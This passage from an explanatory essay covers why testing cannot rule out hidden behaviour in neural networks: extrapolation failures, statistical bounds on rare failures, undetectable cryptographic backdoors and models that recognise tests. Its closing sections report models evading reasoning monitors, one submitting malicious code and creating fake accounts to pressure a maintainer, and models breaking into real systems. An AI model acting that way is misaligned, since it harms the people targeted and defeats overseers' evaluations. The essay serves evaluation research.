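Verification can also cover more than a single pass through a network. One group of problems in the 2025 competition concerns controllers that act repeatedly, in tasks with two to six state variables. As with the deciders for five-state Turing machines, the proof uses a set of states that the system can never leave once inside. In this case, every state in the set is safe. A finite calculation on the weights of a small learned policy can therefore prove that the system will stay safe indefinitely once it is in the set, which no finite amount of observation could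 prove.

The argument works when the network is small and someone can describe the safe set and how the system moves from one situation to the next. The networks in these problems have 1,000 to 4,000 weights and include a model of the controlled system. Nobody has an equivalent description of the surroundings of a language model working on the open internet.

Transformers are also harder to verify than feedforward networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works on verifying them. Bergsträßer and colleagues explain part of the difficulty. They show that, for each n, a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n can reject every input shorter than 2^(2ⁿ) symbols and accept some longer one. With n = 5, the shortest accepted input has at least 2^32 symbols, or about 4.3 billion.

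An accepted input must list, in order, every value of a counter with 2ⁿ binary digits. The transformer checks that each line of the list follows from the one before, so it doesn't have to count that high itself. Each digit has a label giving its position. Attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look up earlier parts of its input, finds the digit with the same label in the previous line. A few simple comparisons then confirm that the counter has gone up by one.

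Deciding whether a transformer of this kind accepts any input at all can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the network. This theorem applies to idealised transformers, whose attention picks out exactly one position and whose input can have any length. A deployed model with a million-token window cannot receive an input of 4.3 billion symbols. But for a tester, this small network resembles the policies built from busy beavers, because it behaves the same way in every test anyone could run and only its rules show that it can behave differently.

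### Whether a network is a short program

Someone who wants to understand the 25-state Goldbach machine can read the 50 entries in its table one by one. Reading the 70 billion weights of a language model at one per second would take about 2,200 years, and a single weight means little by itself. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, more than three billion times the 42 bytes of the Goldbach table. By this measure, the model is a very long program, but its length doesn't make it easier to predict, because a long program can contain a short one.

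A table listing a trained network's output for every context would need about 10^5,301,030 rows, while the weights take only about 10¹² bits. Training can't have stored a separate answer for each context, so the network must apply common rules to many contexts. This is the main reason an auditor can learn anything about untested inputs from tests.

Fixing a network's size still leaves a great many possible policies. An observer who predicts a 25-state machine by majority vote, as described earlier, makes at most 335 mistakes. For a network with 70 billion 16-bit weights, the same method makes at most 1.12 trillion mistakes.

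The shortest description of a policy may also be much shorter than its weights. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules. If every step of such a training run is reproducible, the training code, the rules and the random seed determine all the weights, so they completely describe the finished policy in far fewer bits than a list of the weights. This doesn't work for a language model, because the description would have to include its training text. For GPT-3, that text takes up about a terabyte before compression, nearly three times as much as the model's 175 billion weights at 16 bits each.

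A policy trained through self-play can therefore be a short program in the same sense as the Goldbach machine, but the short description doesn't help an auditor much. The training code shows how the weights were produced. To find out what the policy does, the auditor would have to repeat the training and then study the resulting network.

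## Where trained networks do hide behaviour from tests

Two networks that act identically in training get the same score, even if one would change its behaviour a million steps later. Training therefore neither removes such a change nor builds it in. A network's behaviour outside its training conditions is a by-product of what it learned within them.

Researchers can study these by-products by running a trained network for longer than it ran in training, or by giving it kinds of input not used in training.

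### Running small networks past their training

Networks that apply the same block of layers repeatedly are convenient for such experiments because anyone can add repetitions after training. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained such networks on 32-bit strings. For each position, the network had to output 1 if the string contained an odd number of 1s up to that point and 0 otherwise, so the right answer for 1011 is 1101. On 40-bit strings, the networks got 25 to 35% right with the nine to eleven repetitions used in training, and more than 90% with extra repetitions.

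Networks of this design broke down when they ran for much longer. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this overthinking and describes two changes to address it. The network receives the original problem again at every repetition, and part of its training starts from a partial solution produced by a random number of earlier repetitions. The second change is meant to keep the network from counting repetitions and learning behaviour specific to, say, the fifth. It therefore directly discourages the kind of counter that drives the delayed-change policy described earlier.

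After training on 32-bit strings with at most 30 repetitions, the new networks solved over 97% of 512-bit strings in about 200 repetitions, while the old design solved none. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes and 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201. When Bansal and colleagues erased a maze network's internal state after 50 repetitions, which would have reset any counter stored there, the network solved the maze again.

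Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) retested one of these maze networks in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. In every training maze, the starting point had only one way out. When they allowed the start to have several, a change that would hardly matter to a person, accuracy fell from 100% to 72%, even on 9×9 mazes, and more repetitions didn't help.

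The network also had trouble with mazes that contain loops. On these it mostly behaved like a known method that blocks off dead ends until only the solution is left, which fails on loops because a loop has no dead end. The network's output matched the method's, mistakes included, on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. But the method can handle a start with several exits, which the network had trouble with, so the network had learned something slightly different. Tests on ever larger mazes of the original kind would never have revealed this difference.

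Other networks do go wrong when they run for longer. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why extra repetitions can first help and then hurt. Its simplified network receives points, some joined by lines, and must work out which pairs are connected, directly or through other points. Each repetition triples the distance over which the network can follow a connection. A network trained with three repetitions on paths of four points got every pair right on paths of 16 points when it ran for six repetitions. It missed connections when it ran for too few repetitions and reported connections that didn't exist when it ran for too many.

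The cause is a small flaw left over from training, a factor γ slightly below 1 that weakens the network's information about the lines. After t repetitions, the network has applied this factor (3ᵗ − 1)/2 times. Suppose γ is 0.999:

| Repetitions | Times the factor applies | Share of the signal left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (as in training) | 13 | 99% |
| 6 | 364 | 69% |
| 7 | 1,093 | 34% |
| 8 | 3,280 | 4% |

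A flaw that removes 1% of the signal in training removes nearly all of it five repetitions later. But Yang and colleagues can calculate γ from the training examples and the number of training repetitions, so they can guarantee a safe range for a given set of points without running the network.

### Identical scores in training, different behaviour afterwards

*LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) gives networks a harder task, simulating Rule 30, which updates a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, using a simple rule about neighbouring cells. The rule is chaotic, so one wrong cell soon causes errors in much of the row. The networks, which have between 49,000 and 82,000 weights, learned to predict the row up to 12 steps ahead and then had to continue beyond that.

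In six of the designs, part of the stored information fades at each step. The simplest multiplies the old state by 0.9 before adding the new result, so a small error shrinks to about half after six or seven steps. Kavuncu and Hafez trained each design five times from different random starting weights. All 30 of these networks were still almost perfect at step 60, and 29 of them got more than half of the rows entirely right at step 1,000. Three designs without fading failed in all 15 runs, between steps 18 and 31. A seventh design also faded information but reached step 60 in only two of five runs, so fading wasn't always enough.

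Many different rules fit the first 12 steps equally well, and Kavuncu and Hafez point out that an auditor cannot tell them apart by measuring accuracy on new examples within that range. The auditor could tell them apart by testing up to step 31, or could get a strong hint from the few lines of code that make the state fade.

Even a fixed design can give different results from one training run to the next. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained networks on problems of length below 20 and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60. They did 32 training runs for binary addition and 18 for each other task. The table gives the average accuracy on the longer problems ± the standard deviation between runs. A problem counts as solved if the network gives the correct answer at any of the numbers of repetitions they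 tried.

| Task | Repetitions equal to the length | Randomly varied by up to 5 | Number chosen by a learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 22% ± 10 | 31% ± 6 | 45% ± 3 |
| Matching brackets | 67% ± 33 | 88% ± 19 | 98% ± 4 |
| Copying | 69% ± 13 | 56% ± 9 | 43% ± 3 |

Varying the number of repetitions during training made the runs more alike, but it also made them perform worse on the copying task. An auditor therefore can't assume that ten training runs are right just because they agree.

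*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) traces such failures to internal states that never occurred in training. One recurrent language model was trained only on texts of 2,048 tokens. By token 8,192, its stored numbers were spread almost twice as widely as at token 2,048, which had not happened in training. More training can make the problem worse. A model with 85 million weights handled long texts early in training but lost the ability as training continued, because it adapted too closely to the states that kept occurring.

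Buitrago Ruiz and Gu fixed the problem by training the models for another 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, and starting each text with the memory left over from a different one. Models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens then handled texts of 128,000.

Many networks of this kind also settle into a fixed or repeating state. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that looped language models lose accuracy when they run for more loops than in training, but that for most tokens the internal state approaches a fixed point. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) found that the stability of such fixed points predicts how well small networks do at chess, sudoku and running totals. The maze network that Knutson and colleagues tested usually ended up alternating between two states, both containing the correct solution.

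This is useful to anyone who can see the network's internal state. If the input stays the same and the state exactly repeats an earlier one, the network is in a loop, as a Turing machine would be. The measured states repeat only approximately, so they don't prove that the network is looping, but they look far more like the states of a looping machine than those of Antihydra, whose tape keeps growing.

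### Language models over many turns

Conversations between language models can also settle into a pattern. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation drifted towards a style typical of that model, whatever the topic, and repeated debates ended similarly. They also describe a finding Anthropic published in 2025 that in more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to thanking each other and finally to exchanging little except symbols. Nobody would guess this from single replies, but it becomes visible within a few dozen turns.

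A more practical problem is that agents' mistakes accumulate over long tasks. If every step succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability rᴴ, so the success rate on 16 steps should be the square of the rate on 8. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested this with a task in which an agent follows a hidden chain, using a tool at each link to find the next. The last column below is the square of the 8-step success rate.

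| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Expected for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |

These models date from 2024 and current agents manage far longer tasks, so the step counts are out of date. Every percentage in Mittal's results is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 attempts per cell. But a drop from 87% to 13% is unlikely to be due to chance, and someone who had tested Qwen2.5-72B only on chains of up to four links would not have known to expect it.

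*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have completed 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22%. A likely reason is that an agent tends to stick to a wrong assumption once it has made one. Averaged over ten models, the success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones.

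Longer tests also reveal somewhat more unsafe behaviour. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes 180 test scenarios in which an automated attacker tries to provoke an agent. With four turns per scenario, 43.3% ended in unsafe behaviour. With ten turns, 49.4% did, a difference of 11 scenarios. The largest rise, from 62.9% to 80%, was in the category meant to cover instability over long interactions.

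In most of these experiments, problems start soon after the range that training or testing covered and get steadily worse, so moderately longer tests can find them. An exception is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model gets caught in a destructive loop in some runs and rarely recovers. These breakdowns aren't clearly connected to the context window filling up. To learn how often they happen, an auditor needs many runs rather than one long one.

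### Failures too rare to turn up in a test

Suppose a policy fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in real use, and an auditor tests it on N inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. The chance that all N tests pass is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about e^(−pN) when p is small. This equals 5% when pN = ln 20, or about 3. If p were larger than about 3/N, all N tests would pass less than 5% of the time, so after N passes the auditor can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N.

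With 100,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.003%. A widely used model might handle a billion requests, and 0.003% of a billion is 30,000. The true number of failures may be zero, but the tests don't rule out 30,000. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion requests would take three billion clean tests.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) does the same calculation starting from the failure rate. If one input in a thousand triggers a failure, a tester needs 1,000 tests on average to find the first failure, 2,996 for a 95% chance of finding one, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

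The bound is attractive because it holds for a policy of any size or design, including a lookup table, a Turing machine that always stops and a network with a trillion weights. It does require that the auditor can recognise a failure, that the policy stays the same, and that the tests resemble real use. If each test is a fresh conversation of ten turns, the bound applies only to such conversations and doesn't cover the thousandth turn of a longer one.

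Testers who look for failures can do much better than random sampling, but only if the failures have some structure. The system in Agarwal's toy example, which answers 0 below a hidden threshold and 1 above it, is about as structured as a system can be. Agarwal proves that n test points fixed in advance always leave a gap of width at least 1/(n + 1) in which the threshold could lie. A tester who chooses each point after seeing the previous answer can halve the gap every time, so 17 tests locate the threshold more precisely than 100,000 evenly spaced ones.

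Red-teaming relies on the same advantage. A tester who notices that a model is slightly too helpful about one dangerous subject can ask more about it. The tester has no such clue when a failure is unconnected to any visible behaviour nearby.

### When a short description helps

The 3/N bound holds only if the tests played no part in choosing the policy. A policy chosen because it passed those tests may have passed by luck, since some bad policies will pass if enough candidates are tried.

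For short programs, we can limit how much luck matters. Call a program bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A particular bad program passes N random tests with probability below e^(−εN). There are about 2³³⁵ programs of 335 bits, the description length of the 25-state Goldbach machine, so the chance that any bad one among them passes is at most 2³³⁵ · e^(−εN). Setting this to 5% gives

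ε = (335 ln 2 + ln 20) / N.

For N = 100,000, that is about 235/100,000, or 0.24%. With 95% confidence, every 335-bit program that fits all 100,000 examples errs on at most about 0.24% of such inputs, even if someone searched all 2³³⁵ programs to find one that fits. Shortness helps an auditor here because there aren't enough short programs for a very wrong one to fit so much data by accident.

The result is weaker than the 0.003% from fresh tests, because it also has to cover the search. It becomes useless for large networks. For a model with 70 billion weights, or 1.12 trillion bits, the formula gives a failure rate of at most 7.8 million, but no failure rate can exceed 1. Reaching 0.24% would take about 330 trillion independent examples. Many large networks still do very well on new data, but this argument doesn't explain why, and their auditor has to run fresh tests.

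Even for short programs, the bound covers only inputs like the ones in the test. The earlier addition function, which gives a wrong sum if the Goldbach machine halts within *a* steps, is very short. It would pass 100,000 random tests with numbers of ordinary size, and the bound would correctly imply that it almost never errs on such numbers. Whether it errs on numbers above 10⁷³ depends on Goldbach's conjecture, and tests on ordinary numbers provide no evidence about that.

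### When the inputs in use differ from the tests

A failure that is rare in testing matters most when it is common in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on drives with hardly any snow and then sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter.

Srivastava's theorem about this case compares two models, one safe and one unsafe. They behave identically except on certain trigger inputs, where their behaviour is completely different. Triggers make up at most a fraction ε of the test inputs but at least a larger fraction δ of the inputs in use. L is the extra harm per trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random tests, an auditor who sees only outputs has to estimate the harm per use. Whatever method the auditor applies, for at least one of the two models the average error is at least

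(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

How much the auditor can learn depends on mε, the expected number of triggers in the test. Suppose triggers make up one in a million test inputs and one in ten inputs in use, and a network with the hidden behaviour causes the maximum harm on every trigger. The true harm per use is then either 0 or 10% of the maximum, depending on whether the network has the behaviour. With 100,000 tests, mε is 0.1, and the auditor has a 90% chance of seeing no trigger. The theorem guarantees an error of at least 2.3 percentage points. An auditor who ignored the tests and always answered "5%" would be off by 5 points, so the tests can't help much. With three million tests, the auditor would probably find a trigger.

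In Srivastava's second theorem, the triggers are scattered at random, so each new test has the same chance ε of hitting one, however cleverly the auditor chooses it. The bound on the error is then (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.00002 percentage points in the same example. Randomly scattered triggers are as rare in use as in testing, so missing them does little damage on average.

Rare triggers are a serious danger only if something makes them common after the test. In the snow example, the auditor can guard against this by finding out where people will drive. Guarding against it is much harder if somebody wants the triggers to stay hidden.

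### Backdoors that someone plants on purpose

Srivastava's third theorem adds such a person, who is present where the model is used and can produce triggers at any time with a secret key. Testers without the key can't find a trigger except by extraordinary luck. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no tester with realistic computing power can then do better than guessing at telling the safe model from the unsafe one, even though every input the model receives in use may be a trigger.

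The theorem needs part (d) of the claim, because the tester is allowed to see only the model's answers. Srivastava notes that the theorem fails if the tester can separately run the calculation the model uses to recognise a trigger. Like most of cryptography, the theorem also depends on an unproved assumption.

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved a related theorem in 2022. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor (a hidden way to change its output) that no efficient test of the model's behaviour can detect. The altered model performs as well as one without the backdoor, and someone without the secret key can't find an input on which the two differ.

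These theorems come closer to supporting the original claim than any counterexample search does. The backdoor works today, it can do harm within an ordinary deployment, and no realistic amount of testing finds it. But someone has to build it deliberately. Training that nobody has tampered with involves no secret key, and nothing in it would lead to the mathematics needed to protect one. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems concern models built to be as hard to test as possible, and don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

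A company should therefore take the theorems seriously if it buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. If it trained the model itself and controlled who had access to the training, a trigger that requires no cryptography is the greater risk.

### Models that recognise tests

That trigger is the difference between a test and real use. A model that behaves well whenever it appears to be in a test, and differently otherwise, has an ε close to 0 and a δ close to 1. More tests of the same kind don't help, because mε stays near zero however large m is. This trigger is also much easier to learn than a cryptographic one, because test scenarios often look artificial and a model trained on a lot of text about AI testing has many cues for recognising them.

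OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

In a test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario with several models and published its investigation in October. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. We can't tell from the number of attacks whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising tests.

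Models don't always behave better when they believe they are being tested. When the institute told Claude Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks didn't fall. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Believing that it was only a test seems to have made them behave worse.

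In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
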